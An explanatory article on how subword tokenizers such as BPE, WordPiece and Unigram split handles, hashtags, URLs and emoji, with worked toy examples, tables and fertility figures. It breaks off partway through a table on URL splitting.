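# How subword tokenizers split handles, hashtags, URLs and other rare text, and what the splitting costs

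## What is a subword tokenizer, and when does it fragment text?

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a character or a byte (the unit of storage that holds one English letter). Most current models use subword tokenizers, which keep common words whole and build everything else out of shorter pieces. For example, "summer" is usually a single token, while a newly invented username is usually split into several.

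Fragmentation is the splitting of a word, name or other meaningful string into several tokens. It most affects strings that were rare in the tokenizer's training text, such as usernames, hashtags, web addresses and dialect spellings. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) lists some of the properties that researchers have studied as effects of tokenizer choice, including the cost of running a model in different languages and how well it spells, does arithmetic and handles noisy text.

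### From characters to a model's output

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook used at Leiden University, shows how a subword tokenizer splits the sentence "Leiden is beautiful in summer." into seven tokens: "Lei", "##den", "is", "beautiful", "in", "summer" and the full stop. The two hash signs mark a piece that continues the word before it and are unrelated to hashtags. The tokenizer splits only "Leiden", the name of a mid-sized Dutch city, and keeps the four ordinary words and the full stop whole.

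Every token the tokenizer can produce is on a fixed list, the vocabulary, and has an ID number. The tokenizer passes the model a sequence of these numbers. In *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers outside the field, Barolo (2026) explains that the numbers are only labels, so they don't show that "cat" is more closely related to "dog" than to "democracy".

The model therefore begins by looking up each ID in a table with one row per token. The row is the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the token. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the length of this list as 768 to 16,384 numbers in leading models. Training adjusts the numbers so that tokens found in similar surroundings end up with similar lists. A vocabulary of V tokens with embeddings of length d needs a table of V × d numbers, so 200,000 tokens with 4,000 numbers each would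 need 800 million. The table's size is one practical reason the vocabulary doesn't include every string people have ever typed.

A token's starting embedding is the same wherever the token appears. The model's layers then update it using the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets a different representation beside "river" than beside "deposited". The tokenizer splits "Leiden" into two tokens, and neither starting embedding represents the city, so the same layers have to combine them to represent it.

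What happens at the end depends on the kind of model. The models behind chatbots are generative. They convert the final numbers at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then into probabilities, by the formula

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where z(i) is the score of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The system picks a next token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

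Encoder models do not write text this way. The best known is BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018. It is trained largely by hiding some of the tokens, usually 15%, and predicting them from the words on both sides. Given a text, BERT returns a set of embeddings rather than a next word, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out. To build a classifier, developers add a small final layer that converts those embeddings into a label such as "abusive" or "not abusive". Encoders are older and smaller than the models in the news. But sorting social-media posts takes a bounded input and produces a label, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) still recommends encoders for such tasks, partly because they are cheaper to adapt.

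An encoder only has to process the pieces of a fragmented string, but a generative model may also have to produce them correctly and in order.

### Why neither words nor characters

For years, language models used a list of words as their vocabulary. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015), the paper that brought subwords into wide use, reports that neural translation systems of the mid-2010s typically had room for 30,000 to 50,000 words. Systems commonly replaced any other word with a single placeholder, the unknown token, so the model received the same embedding for a surname, a typing error and the name of a new drug.

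*Between words and characters* (Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2021), a history of the subject, describes why replacing rare words with placeholders became unworkable. A system that writes text cannot show placeholders to its readers. The discarded words are often central to a passage's meaning. And languages with richer word formation than English have too many rare forms to discard.

Making the word list longer has limited benefit. Sennrich and colleagues counted 1.75 million distinct words in German training text of about 100 million words, yet a separate set of news articles contained 1,079 words that were not among them. A longer list also adds words that appear too rarely for the model to learn much about them. In that training data, the 50,000th most common word appeared 60 times and the 500,000th only twice. A system that kept 500,000 words whole did badly on the rarest of them,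 but did better on even rarer words, which it split into pieces. Giving a rare string its own token therefore may not help.

Splitting text into single characters almost eliminates unknown words but makes sequences much longer. Subwords are a compromise between characters and whole words. Sennrich and colleagues built their subwords with byte-pair encoding (BPE), a 1994 data-compression method that they adapted to merge characters and pieces that often occur side by side. Their counts for the German text illustrate the trade-off.

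| Unit | Tokens in the training text | Distinct tokens | Unknown tokens in the test articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 100 million | 1,750,000 | 1,079 |
| Single characters | 550 million | 3,000 | 0 |
| BPE subwords | 112 million | 63,000 | 0 |

The text grew by 12% and the unknown words disappeared. Translation of rare words also improved. On English-to-German words outside the 50,000 most common, the best subword system scored 41.8% on a measure that combines precision and recall, while a word-level system with a back-up dictionary scored 36.8%. On words entirely absent from the training data, however, the word-level system did better, scoring 36.8% to the subword system's 33.6%. Many of those words were names, which the word-level system copied unchanged. Copying is usually the correct way to translate a name between English and German, and rebuilding the name from pieces creates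 more chances for error.

According to *The Foundations of Tokenization* (Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues, 2024), BPE and related methods soon replaced the earlier rule-based tokenizers. Leading models rely almost exclusively on subword tokenizers, but *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) finds no consensus on which of their properties makes them work so well.

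The case against smaller units has also become narrower. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared models that read bytes with models that read subwords. A typical subword covers about four bytes, so a byte model has about four times as many positions to process. The byte models predicted text better at equal model size, though they also used two extra training techniques, so the unit of text doesn't fully explain their advantage. The subword models always predicted better at equal training computation. Longer sequences therefore still require more computation, but some of it is useful.

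### The tokenizer comes first

Developers build a model in two separate steps. They first run an algorithm such as BPE over a body of text, the tokenizer-training corpus, to produce the vocabulary. Then they fix the tokenizer and train the model on text split with it. Training the model cannot change the tokenizer, as *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) notes, even if its splits suit the text poorly.

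The algorithm assigns tokens mainly by frequency, so the corpus it is trained on affects which strings get their own token. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) give the example of the typo "teh" in *TokSuite*. A tokenizer built on raw web text may well have a token for it, while one built on carefully edited text probably will not. They also point out that the tokenizer of Google's T5 model cannot represent curly brackets, which makes T5 a poor choice for many programming languages.

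The two steps can use different text and even be done by different people. Meta's OPT models reused OpenAI's GPT-2 tokenizer, and several other open models have also borrowed theirs. A string can therefore be common in a model's training text and still be split into pieces, because it was rare in the older text used to build the vocabulary.

Besides frequency, a set of rules called the pre-tokenizer limits which tokens can form. Before the algorithm counts anything, these rules usually cut the text at spaces, punctuation or digits, and in most tokenizers no token may cross a cut. "New York", though very common, cannot become a token if the pre-tokenizer has separated the two words. The rules differ between models. GPT-2's separate "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while those of BLOOM, a multilingual model, allow it to become a single token. GPT-4's cut long numbers into groups of three digits,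 so "1337" becomes "133" and "7". Such rules seem to help, since *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) cites several studies in which removing them made models worse. But people wrote them for ordinary prose, and web addresses contain much more punctuation and many more digits.

(Readers of older papers should know that "tokenization" used to mean this first cut into words and punctuation marks. The name moved to the later step when subwords arrived.)

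Some tokenizers output an unknown token for any character that was absent from the corpus they were trained on. Others use byte fallback. Their vocabulary includes all 256 possible bytes, so they can encode any character as its raw bytes, but a single unusual character may take several tokens.

### Measuring fragmentation

Researchers measure how much a tokenizer fragments text with two figures. Fertility is the average number of tokens per word, and the share of split words is the fraction of words cut into two or more tokens. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (2020) explains that fertility measures how aggressively a tokenizer splits, while the share of split words measures how often it does so. A fertility of 1 means that every word in the text is in the vocabulary. In *Tokka-Bench*, Gubler (2026) measured a fertility of about 1.3 on English web pages with the tokenizer of gpt-oss, a model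 whose weights OpenAI published in 2025.

Handles, hashtags and URLs differ a lot from the words in those web pages. A handle is an @ sign followed by a username, typically made of letters, digits and underscores. A hashtag is a # sign followed by a word, or by several words run together. A URL is a web address, with a domain name and often a path in a set order, separated by punctuation. Mielke and colleagues group URLs with numbers, as sequences with their own grammar. None of the three contains a space, so a program that splits text at spaces will count each as one word.

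An invented post might read "thanks @marlowfenn for the great #sourdoughsunday tips loafly.example/r7". The hypothetical split below does not come from any real tokenizer.

| Words | Hypothetical tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| thanks, for, the, great, tips | one each | 5 |
| @marlowfenn | @ · mar · low · fen · n | 5 |
| #sourdoughsunday | # · sour · dough · sunday | 4 |
| loafly.example/r7 | lo · af · ly · . · example · / · r · 7 | 8 |

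The post has 8 words and 22 tokens, so its fertility is 22 / 8 = 2.75. Three of the 8 words (37.5%) are split, and they account for 17 of the 22 tokens. The other five words are one token each. If the tokenizer had split the URL into its 17 characters, fertility would have risen to almost 3.9, but the share of split words would have stayed the same.

Both figures also depend on what counts as a word. If a researcher counts every punctuation mark as a separate word, the same post has 14 words, of which 4 are split, and its fertility falls to about 1.6, although the tokens are the same. Fertilities from different studies are comparable only if the studies counted words in the same way, and the choice makes the most difference in text full of handles and links.

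Fragmentation can cause three problems. First, it can obscure meaning. The model has no embedding for @marlowfenn, only embeddings for pieces such as "low" that it learned mostly from unrelated words. The hashtag is less affected, since "sour", "dough" and "sunday" are good clues to its topic. Second, it can reduce accuracy. If the layers do not combine the pieces properly, a classifier may mislabel the post, or a chatbot may misspell the handle. Third, it produces more tokens, which require more computation, raise the bill where companies charge by the token, and leave less room in the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. For speakers of some languages, everything they write takes extra tokens.

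Counting tokens is enough to show how much splitting lengthens the token sequence, but establishing the other two effects requires experiments on trained models. Gubler, for one, does not claim that fertility predicts how well a model performs.

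## How do BPE and WordPiece cut a string they have never seen?

Byte-pair encoding and WordPiece, the method Google used for BERT, both have a training step and an encoding step. Training runs once, over the tokenizer-training corpus, and produces the vocabulary. Encoding cuts every text into tokens from that vocabulary. A username invented yesterday was not in the training corpus, so it must be built from pieces that were common in other words.

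A tokenizer needs an encoding rule as well as a vocabulary, because the vocabulary may allow more than one way to split a string and the rule picks one. *Objective vs. Search* (Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel, 2026) gives the example of a vocabulary containing a, aa and aaa, which allows several splits of the string "aaa". BPE and WordPiece have different encoding rules and usually different vocabularies too.

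A very small corpus is enough to follow both methods by hand. The one used here contains "low" 5 times, "lower" twice, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. Sennrich and colleagues used the same words and counts to demonstrate BPE, but they also put a special mark at the end of every word, which this example omits for simplicity.

### How BPE learns its vocabulary

BPE training starts with single characters, so the ten different letters in the corpus become the first ten tokens. The algorithm then repeatedly counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, joins the most frequent pair wherever it occurs, and adds the joined string to the vocabulary. It ignores pairs that cross from one word into the next, so it can work from a list of distinct words and their counts.

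In the toy corpus, "es" occurs 6 times in "newest" and 3 times in "widest", for a total of 9. The pair s+t also occurs 9 times, and no pair is more common. If the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of e+s, and breaks later ties suitably, the first six merges are these:

| Merge | Pair | Times it occurs | New token | Tokens left in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 79 |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | 70 |
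| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | 61 |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo | 54 |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low | 47 |
| 5 | n + e | 6 | ne | 41 |
| 6 | ne + w | 6 | new | 35 |

The vocabulary now has 16 tokens, the ten letters and six merged strings. The four words are now split as low, low|e|r, new|est and w|i|d|est, where each bar marks a cut. One more merge would make "newest" a single token.

Each merge lowers the last column by the number in the third, because joining a pair saves one token wherever the pair occurs. Yavuz and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so merging the most frequent pair shortens the text as much as any single merge can. BPE is still a compression method, as it was in 1994. But it picks the best merge at each step without looking ahead, so the resulting vocabulary is not necessarily the best possible. Finding the best one is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient way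 to do it.

The number of merges is the only setting that developers have to choose. The vocabulary's size is the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges, plus a few special tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, for example, comes from 256 starting symbols, 50,000 merges and one special token that marks the end of a text.

### How WordPiece learns its vocabulary

WordPiece training is harder to describe, because Google never released its original code. Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization*, a lesson from the company whose software many developers use to run open models, reconstructs the algorithm from published papers and warns that the reconstruction may not be fully accurate. In this version, WordPiece also starts from characters and merges pairs, but it ranks the pairs by a score instead of a count:

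score(a, b) = count(ab) / (count(a) × count(b))

The division favours pairs whose parts rarely appear apart. In the toy corpus, i and d occur 3 times each, always together in "widest". The letter e occurs 17 times, but only 9 times before an s.

| Pair | Times the pair occurs | Times each part occurs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| i + d | 3 | 3 and 3 | 0.33 |
| l + o | 7 | 7 and 7 | 0.14 |
| s + t | 9 | 9 and 9 | 0.11 |
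| e + s | 9 | 17 and 9 | 0.06 |
| w + e | 8 | 16 and 17 | 0.03 |

WordPiece therefore merges i+d first, while BPE starts with e+s. The i+d merge saves only 3 tokens and is not among BPE's first six merges. Multiplying a pair's score by the total number of tokens, 79, gives the ratio of its actual frequency to the frequency expected if the letters were in random order. This ratio is about 26 for i+d and about 5 for e+s.

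(These scores ignore the ## marks that WordPiece puts on pieces that continue a word. With the marks, the w that starts "widest" is a different symbol from the w inside "low", and w+i ties with i+d at 0.33.)

It is doubtful that Google's tokenizers were built with this score. According to *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), the original algorithm of 2012 added whichever pair most increased the likelihood of the training data under a language model. To save time, it tested only promising pairs and added several at once. The simplest such model treats every token as an independent draw, which gives the corpus a log-likelihood of

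L = Σ n(t) × ln(n(t) / N),

where n(t) is the number of times token t occurs and N is the total number of tokens. In the toy corpus, merging s+t raises L by 28, e+s by 16 and i+d by only 13. A tokenizer that followed likelihood strictly would start with s+t, a merge that BPE could equally well have made. The usual score gives a different answer because it leaves out a factor. Yavuz and colleagues show that the gain in likelihood also depends on how often the pair occurs, so a rare pair gains little even if its parts always appear together.

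Google's descriptions of WordPiece also differ. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), the paper that made WordPiece widely known, says in one sentence that the method maximises likelihood and in the next that it minimises the number of pieces in the corpus. The documentation of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, distinguishes a "bottom-up" WordPiece, which merges characters much as BPE does, from a "top-down" version used for BERT. The program Google has published for the top-down version does not use the score.

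The top-down program starts from whole words. It counts every string of letters inside them, then goes through the strings from longest to shortest and keeps those that are common enough. Whenever it keeps a string, it subtracts that string's count from the counts of the shorter strings it begins with. If "human" occurs 113 times, "humas" occurs 3 times and the threshold is 100, then "huma" has a count of 116. Keeping "human" lowers that count to 3, so the program drops "huma". It then repeats the process a few times, counting only strings that start where the previous vocabulary would cut a word. This removes pieces such as "##uman", which encoding would never use.

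Hugging Face's software trains its "WordPiece" vocabularies with BPE because its developers are not sure how the original training method worked. "WordPiece" now refers more reliably to a way of encoding text than to a way of learning a vocabulary.

### Encoding an unseen string

A BPE tokenizer stores its merges in the order it learned them. To encode a new word, it splits the word into characters and applies the merges in that order. The invented string "lones" does not occur in the toy corpus, but all its letters do.

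| Merge | Effect on "lones" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | l o n e s |
| 1. e + s | joins the last two letters | l o n es |
| 2. es + t | none, as there is no t | l o n es |
| 3. l + o | joins the first two letters | lo n es |
| 4. lo + w | none, as there is no w | lo n es |
| 5. n + e | none, as the e is already part of "es" | lo n es |
| 6. ne + w | none | lo n es |

The result is lo|n|es. Real tokenizers have tens of thousands of merges, so going through the whole list for each word would be slow. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes a quicker method that looks only at the pairs present in the word and repeatedly joins the highest-ranked one.

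WordPiece stores the vocabulary but not the merges. To encode a word, it finds the longest token that matches the beginning, cuts there, and repeats on the remainder. Song and colleagues trace this method, known as maximum matching, to 1980s programs that divided Chinese text into words. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) points out that maximum matching works with any subword vocabulary, so it can also be run on the 16 tokens that BPE learned from the toy corpus.

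If we ignore the ## marks, the rule first tries "lones", "lone" and "lon", none of which is in the vocabulary, and then finds "lo". The longest token at the start of the remaining "nes" is "ne", which leaves "s", also a token. The result is lo|ne|s.

With the same vocabulary, the two rules produce the same number of tokens but put the e in different pieces. BPE joins the e to the s because e+s was common in the corpus and so ranks above n+e. Longest-match-first joins the e to the n because it works from left to right and reaches the n first.

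Sometimes the number of tokens differs as well. BPE encodes "nest" as n|est. Longest-match-first takes "ne" first and then has to split "st", which is not in the vocabulary, so it produces ne|s|t. Taking the longest match at the start of a word can leave a remainder that needs more tokens.

Small changes to a string can also move cuts that are not next to the change. Both rules encode "lone" as lo|ne. If a user adds an s, longest-match-first produces lo|ne|s, but BPE produces lo|n|es. A reader would see "lones" as a possible plural of "lone", but a model that uses the BPE tokenizer receives two sequences that share only their first token.

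The way training breaks ties can also change how a string is split. Four of the six merges in the toy corpus were ties. If BPE had started with s+t instead of e+s, its second merge would still have produced "est", but the vocabulary would have contained "st" instead of "es", and "lones" would have been split into lo|ne|s. In a real corpus, ties are most likely late in training, when the remaining pairs are rare, and these late merges also determine whether an uncommon name gets a token.

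After six merges, the corpus in the toy example consists entirely of the tokens "low", "e", "r", "new", "est", "w", "i" and "d". The vocabulary also contains "lo", "n" and "es", but every occurrence of them has been merged into a longer token. A model trained only on this corpus would learn nothing about these three pieces of "lones", because it would never see them. A token that a model saw rarely or never during training is called an under-trained token.

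Sennrich and colleagues noticed the same effect in their German-English work. Their vocabulary included the piece "safeguar", although BPE had merged every "safeguar" in the training text into "safeguard". They found no such pieces in their test articles and suggested undoing merges if one appeared.

In large corpora, most intermediate pieces still appear as tokens in some other word. Yavuz and colleagues trained a BPE tokenizer with about 128,000 tokens, and 98.9% of them appeared at least once in a separate set of 47,384 documents. A single appearance is enough to count, though, and some tokens are very rare. In *MinGram*, Land (2026) trained a BPE vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens and found 172 that appeared less than once in every ten million tokens of the model's training text.

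### Why the cuts ignore meaning

Neither method represents what a string means. Training uses counts of neighbouring symbols, and encoding compares letters with a stored list. A meaningful piece gets a token only if it is also frequent, and an encoder uses that token wherever the letters match and the method's rule allows it.

Splitting by frequency often produces meaningful pieces. BPE learned "est" from the toy corpus because two different words ended in it, both superlatives. Endings and the parts of compound words recur across a language, so a method based on recurring strings will pick up many of them. Sennrich and colleagues examined 100 rare words in their German data and found that 56 were compounds, whose meaning a translator could often work out from the parts.

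Familiar pieces are a poor guide to meaning when they appear in an unrelated word. The model starts from the same embedding for "est" in n|est as in "newest", although "nest" is not a superlative. In Land's comparison of tokenizers, BPE splits "spaceship" into sp|aces|hip, which contains the unrelated words "aces" and "hip". *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* gives an example in which WordPiece splits "Jet" into J|et and "feud" into fe|ud, and like the others, these splits follow the tokenizer's rules correctly.

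Names benefit less than compounds because many, like @marlowfenn, have no meaningful parts for a well-placed cut to preserve. In the sample of 100 rare German words, 21 were names.

BPE and WordPiece split each word without using the rest of the sentence, so they always split the same string the same way. This default split is called the canonical tokenization. The model's layers have to determine which sense of a word such as "bank" the writer meant.

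This consistency can also help a translation system copy names. The Google paper used one shared vocabulary for both languages, which guaranteed that a name would be split into the same pieces in the source sentence and the translation. The model could then learn to copy the pieces, even if they made no sense. Sennrich and colleagues gave the same reason for training BPE on both languages together.

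### Characters outside the vocabulary

The tokenizer could encode "Lones" because it had a token for each letter. BPE and WordPiece handle a character without a token very differently.

When WordPiece's search for the longest match reaches a character that no token begins with, the tokenizer discards the pieces it has already found and replaces the entire word with the unknown token. According to Hugging Face, ordinary BPE replaces only the unfamiliar character.

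The ## marks make the problem slightly worse because a letter at the start of a word and the same letter inside one are separate tokens. In the toy corpus, n occurs only at the start of words. With the marks, WordPiece would match the "lo" in "lones", find no token for an n inside a word, and turn the whole word into the unknown token. "Snow" would also become the unknown token because no word in the corpus begins with s. Real vocabularies contain ordinary letters in both forms, so the problem mostly affects rare symbols.

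A word can also become unknown because it is too long. According to the documentation for TensorFlow's *text.WordpieceTokenizer*, the tokenizer uses the unknown token for words that exceed a length limit. This can replace a long unbroken string even when all its characters are in the vocabulary.

Early developers accepted some of this loss on purpose. To keep very rare characters from taking up space in a vocabulary of 8,000 to 32,000 pieces, the Google translation system kept only about 500 basic characters for Western languages, and more for Asian ones, and mapped the rest to an unknown character.

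Byte-level BPE, which GPT-2 uses, starts from the 256 possible bytes instead of characters, so it can encode even characters that did not exist when it was trained. UTF-8, the usual format for storing text, uses up to four bytes for characters other than English letters. The original GPT started from characters and needed 478 basic symbols, but a character could still be missing from its vocabulary.

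Some other tokenizers learn their merges from characters and use byte fallback only for characters missing from their vocabulary. The effect on an unfamiliar character is the same.

The bread emoji 🍞 shows the difference. It takes four bytes in UTF-8 (F0 9F 8D 9E in hexadecimal). Suppose someone types "thanks🍞", and each tokenizer has a token for "thanks" but none for the emoji. BERT's pre-tokenizer cuts text at spaces and punctuation. An emoji is neither, so "thanks🍞" reaches WordPiece as one word.

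| Tokenizer | Tokens for "thanks🍞" | Number |
|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | unknown token | 1 |
| BPE on characters | thanks · unknown token | 2 |
| Byte-level BPE, with no merges for these bytes | thanks · F0 · 9F · 8D · 9E | 5 |

WordPiece loses the ordinary word "thanks" along with the emoji because there is no space between them. With a space, it would lose only the emoji. BPE on characters keeps the word but produces the same output whether the emoji is bread, a flame or a crying face. Byte-level BPE keeps everything but uses three more tokens than BPE on characters.

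Fertility is misleading here. WordPiece has the best figure of the three, one token per word, because it replaces each word with an unknown token and so loses the text. Comparisons of fertility between tokenizers should therefore also report how many unknown tokens each produces.

Four tokens is roughly the worst case for a simple emoji. Most emoji begin with the same two bytes, F0 and 9F, so a byte-level BPE tokenizer trained on text with plenty of emoji is likely to merge those two early and may give the most popular emoji their own tokens. Some emoji combine characters, such as a thumbs-up with a skin tone, which is two characters and takes eight bytes.

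Even when a tokenizer can encode an emoji, the model still has to learn what it means. The byte 9F occurs in many unrelated characters and has no meaning by itself, so the model must learn from its training text that these four bytes in this order go with baking. If it rarely saw them, it may treat the emoji as little more than noise. But the information is still in the input, whereas an unknown token removes it before the model starts.

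### Unigram, and what current models use

The main alternative to BPE is Unigram, which Kudo introduced in 2018. It builds its vocabulary in the opposite direction, starting with a very large set of candidate strings, giving each a probability based on how often it occurs, and removing the least useful until the vocabulary is small enough.

Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* illustrates the removal step with a corpus of short words such as "hug", "pug" and "pun". Dropping the candidate "pu" does almost no harm, because the tokenizer can still build "pug" from "p" and "ug". Dropping "ug" would do much more harm, because "hug", "pug" and "hugs" all use it. Each round typically removes the least useful 10% to 20% of candidates, but never single characters, and then recalculates the probabilities.

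To encode a word, Unigram multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each possible split and picks the split with the highest product. Suppose that lo, n, es, ne and s have probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.05. Then lo|n|es scores 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.000024 and lo|ne|s scores 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00001, so Unigram chooses lo|n|es. Because Unigram gives every split a probability, it can also pick splits at random during training, which some developers use to make models less sensitive to any one split.

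Unigram compares whole splits instead of committing to one piece at a time, as BPE and WordPiece do. This often produces more natural cuts, such as space|ship for "spaceship" in Land's examples. But its probabilities are still based on frequency, and it can do worse than BPE. For example, it splits "outspoken" into outs|po|ken, where BPE gives out|spoken.

Whether Unigram makes for better models is unclear. Two studies, one by Land and one by Yavuz and colleagues, trained English language models with each method and measured how many bits the models needed to predict each byte of new text, where lower is better. In Land's study, which trained 20 models per tokenizer, the result was 0.7127 bits with Unigram and 0.7138 with BPE. BPE did better in Yavuz and colleagues' largest English models, with 0.779 bits to Unigram's 0.787. The studies used different training text and different basic symbols,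 and either could explain the reversal. Both gaps were about 1% or less. The gap was larger in Yavuz and colleagues' multilingual models, which needed about 9% more bits on Chinese text with Unigram than with BPE.

Land wrote in June 2026 that nearly all modern language models use subword tokenization based on BPE. Yavuz and colleagues name BPE and Unigram as the two methods behind most tokenizers now in use. Hugging Face lists Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 among the model families that use BPE, and T5 among those that use Unigram. OpenAI's public tokenizer library, tiktoken, also implements BPE, according to *LLM Course Tokenization*, lecture slides from the French computer science laboratory LaBRI.

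WordPiece is now used mainly in BERT and related models, such as DistilBERT and Electra. Many of the classifiers that researchers have tested on social-media posts belong to this family, so their results may partly reflect words that the tokenizer replaced with unknown tokens. A chatbot with a byte-level tokenizer does not lose text this way, though its tokenizer may still split a name into pieces that carry little meaning.

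## Why do handles, hashtags and URLs break into so many pieces?

Most handles, hashtags and URLs were rare in the tokenizer's training corpus or did not yet exist, so few have their own tokens. But even ordinary Wikipedia links and the many hashtags made of very common words can take far more tokens than an ordinary phrase of the same length. The other causes are the pre-tokenizer's rules for punctuation and digits, and the way tokenizers record where a word starts.

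### Hashtags

*Learning to Look Inside* (Pinter, Stent and colleagues, 2021) shows how BERT's tokenizer splits a tweet with three hashtags and the name of a town. The paper uses the "uncased" version of BERT, which converts all text to lower case.

| Part of the tweet | BERT's tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| #simplyleopard | # · simply · ##le · ##opa · ##rd | 5 |
| #4thofjuly | # · 4th · ##of · ##ju · ##ly | 5 |
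| #showmeyourmumu | # · show · ##me · ##you · ##rm · ##um · ##u | 7 |
| @ Town of | @ · town · of | 3 |
| Breckenridge, | br · ##eck · ##en · ##ridge · , | 5 |
| Colorado | colorado | 1 |

The hashtags account for 17 of the 26 tokens. In each one, the pre-tokenizer makes the first cut by splitting off the # as a separate token. According to Apache OpenNLP's *Class BertTokenizer*, which documents a software version of BERT's tokenizer, every punctuation character is isolated before WordPiece runs. WordPiece then treats whatever follows the # as the start of a new word, which is why "simply", "4th" and "show" stay whole.

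The later words in a hashtag are split more often than the first, because no space or punctuation mark separates them. In ordinary text "July" follows a space, so BERT has a token for it at the start of a word. In #4thofjuly it continues a word, which would require the token ##july. The vocabulary doesn't include that token, so WordPiece uses ##ju and ##ly. Short words such as "of" and "me" stay whole, probably because the same letters are common inside other words.

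One missing token can also cause the next word to be split in the wrong place. In #showmeyourmumu, the longest match after "me" is ##you, because the vocabulary has no ##your. That leaves "rmumu", and the next token, ##rm, joins the end of "your" to the beginning of "mumu".

Some splits do less damage than this. If a tokenizer split #countrymusic into country|music, the model would get two familiar words that describe the topic. In #simplyleopard, the tokenizer keeps "simply", which is of little use, and breaks "leopard" into three meaningless pieces. Token counts don't capture this difference, because a hashtag split into five whole words has the same count as a single word split into five fragments.

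Pinter and colleagues took the tweet from a task where a model guesses which emoji the writer used. The correct answer was the US flag, but a classifier based on BERT chose a red heart. They blame the number of tokens and the splitting of #4thofjuly, the tweet's most informative word. That is plausible, but we can't tell from one tweet whether the classifier would have been right if the hashtag had stayed whole.

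GPT-2 and many later models don't use ## marks. Their tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word, so "july" with a space in front and "july" without one are different tokens. In *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025) applied the pre-tokenizers of GPT-2 and Meta's Llama 3 to a sentence containing "#lol". Both cut between the # and the letters. Even the first word of a hashtag can therefore lose its usual token with these tokenizers, because "lol" without a space in front is not the token the model normally gets when someone writes "lol" in a sentence.

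A hashtag's position can also affect how it splits. Llama 3's rules let one character, either a punctuation mark or a space, join the letters after it. In the middle of a sentence, the space before the # takes that place, so the # is split from the letters. At the start of a line there is no space, so "#lol" can stay together and could be a single token.

Capital letters can help a tokenizer find where words begin. Some people capitalize each word in a hashtag, as in #CountryMusic, but an uncased model discards the capitals before WordPiece starts. Source code on docs.rs, a documentation site for Rust, reproduces the rules of several OpenAI tokenizers. The newest of them, o200k, splits text before a capital that follows a lowercase letter, so it would pass "Country" and "Music" to BPE as separate strings but would keep "countrymusic" as one.

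### Handles

A handle can belong to only one account, so people whose names are already taken add digits, underscores or extra letters. The resulting handle often combines a rare name with characters that pre-tokenizers cut apart.

The name may split even without these additions, as "Breckenridge" does in the tweet above. A handle also runs first and last names together, which causes the same problem as in a hashtag. Models differ in how they treat the other characters.

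| Feature of the handle | BERT (uncased) | GPT-2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| @ or underscore before letters | Always cut off | Always cut off | Can join the letters, unless a space comes first |
| Letters next to digits | Can share a token | Always separate | Always separate |
| Runs of digits | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | At most three digits per token |
| Capital letters | Converted to small letters | Kept | Kept |

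BERT's tokenizer splits text at underscores because it treats every keyboard symbol other than letters and digits as punctuation, as a copy of its code in the software library MindNLP shows. It also discards spaces, so "@ Town", where the @ means "at", produces the same two tokens as the handle "@town".

GPT-2's and Llama 3's rules separate letters from digits, so a string that mixes them can never become a single token, however often people write it. Wegmann and colleagues give the example of "b4", short for "before". A handle that ends in a number can't be a single token in those models either. BERT's rules allow both in one token, and "4th" is one of its tokens.

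Long numbers also add tokens. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) tested two Claude models by sending a token-counting service the words "I ate" followed by more and more of a 40-digit number. The count rose at the 1st digit and at every third digit after that, up to the 40th. This suggests that the tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, although the service returns only estimated totals and does not show where the tokens split. If so, the 40 digits take 14 tokens. Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, uses one token per digit, so the same number takes 40.

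Under the rule of three, a handle that ends in a birth year needs at least two tokens for the year, so 1987 becomes 198|7. GPT-2's rules allow the whole year to be one token. Because digits are grouped from the left, an extra digit at the front changes every later group. For example, 21987 becomes 219|87, which shares no token with 198|7.

Handles that alternate between letters and digits take the most tokens for their length. *CASHEWS* (2026), a study of malicious software, compares "Hello World", which takes 2 tokens, with "_0x50e6", which is shorter but takes 6. The second string is a typical name from code that a program has deliberately made hard to read, but plenty of usernames look similar. A pre-tokenizer that separates letters, digits and punctuation would cut the string into six pieces (_, 0, x, 50, e and 6) before BPE began, so no vocabulary could reduce the number.

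### URLs

A URL combines parts that millions of other links share, such as "https", "www" and ".com", with parts that may occur nowhere else. It also contains a lot of punctuation, so the pre-tokenizer's rules alone split it into many pieces. Wegmann and colleagues' example text includes a URL with only ordinary words, the address of Wikipedia's English article on sarcasm. The table shows the cuts that each model's rules require.

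| Rules | Pieces | Minimum number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (uncased) | https · : · / · / · en · . · wikipedia · . · org · / · wiki · / · sarcasm | 13 |
| GPT-2 | https · :// · en · . · wikipedia · . · org · / · wiki · / · Sarcasm | 11 |
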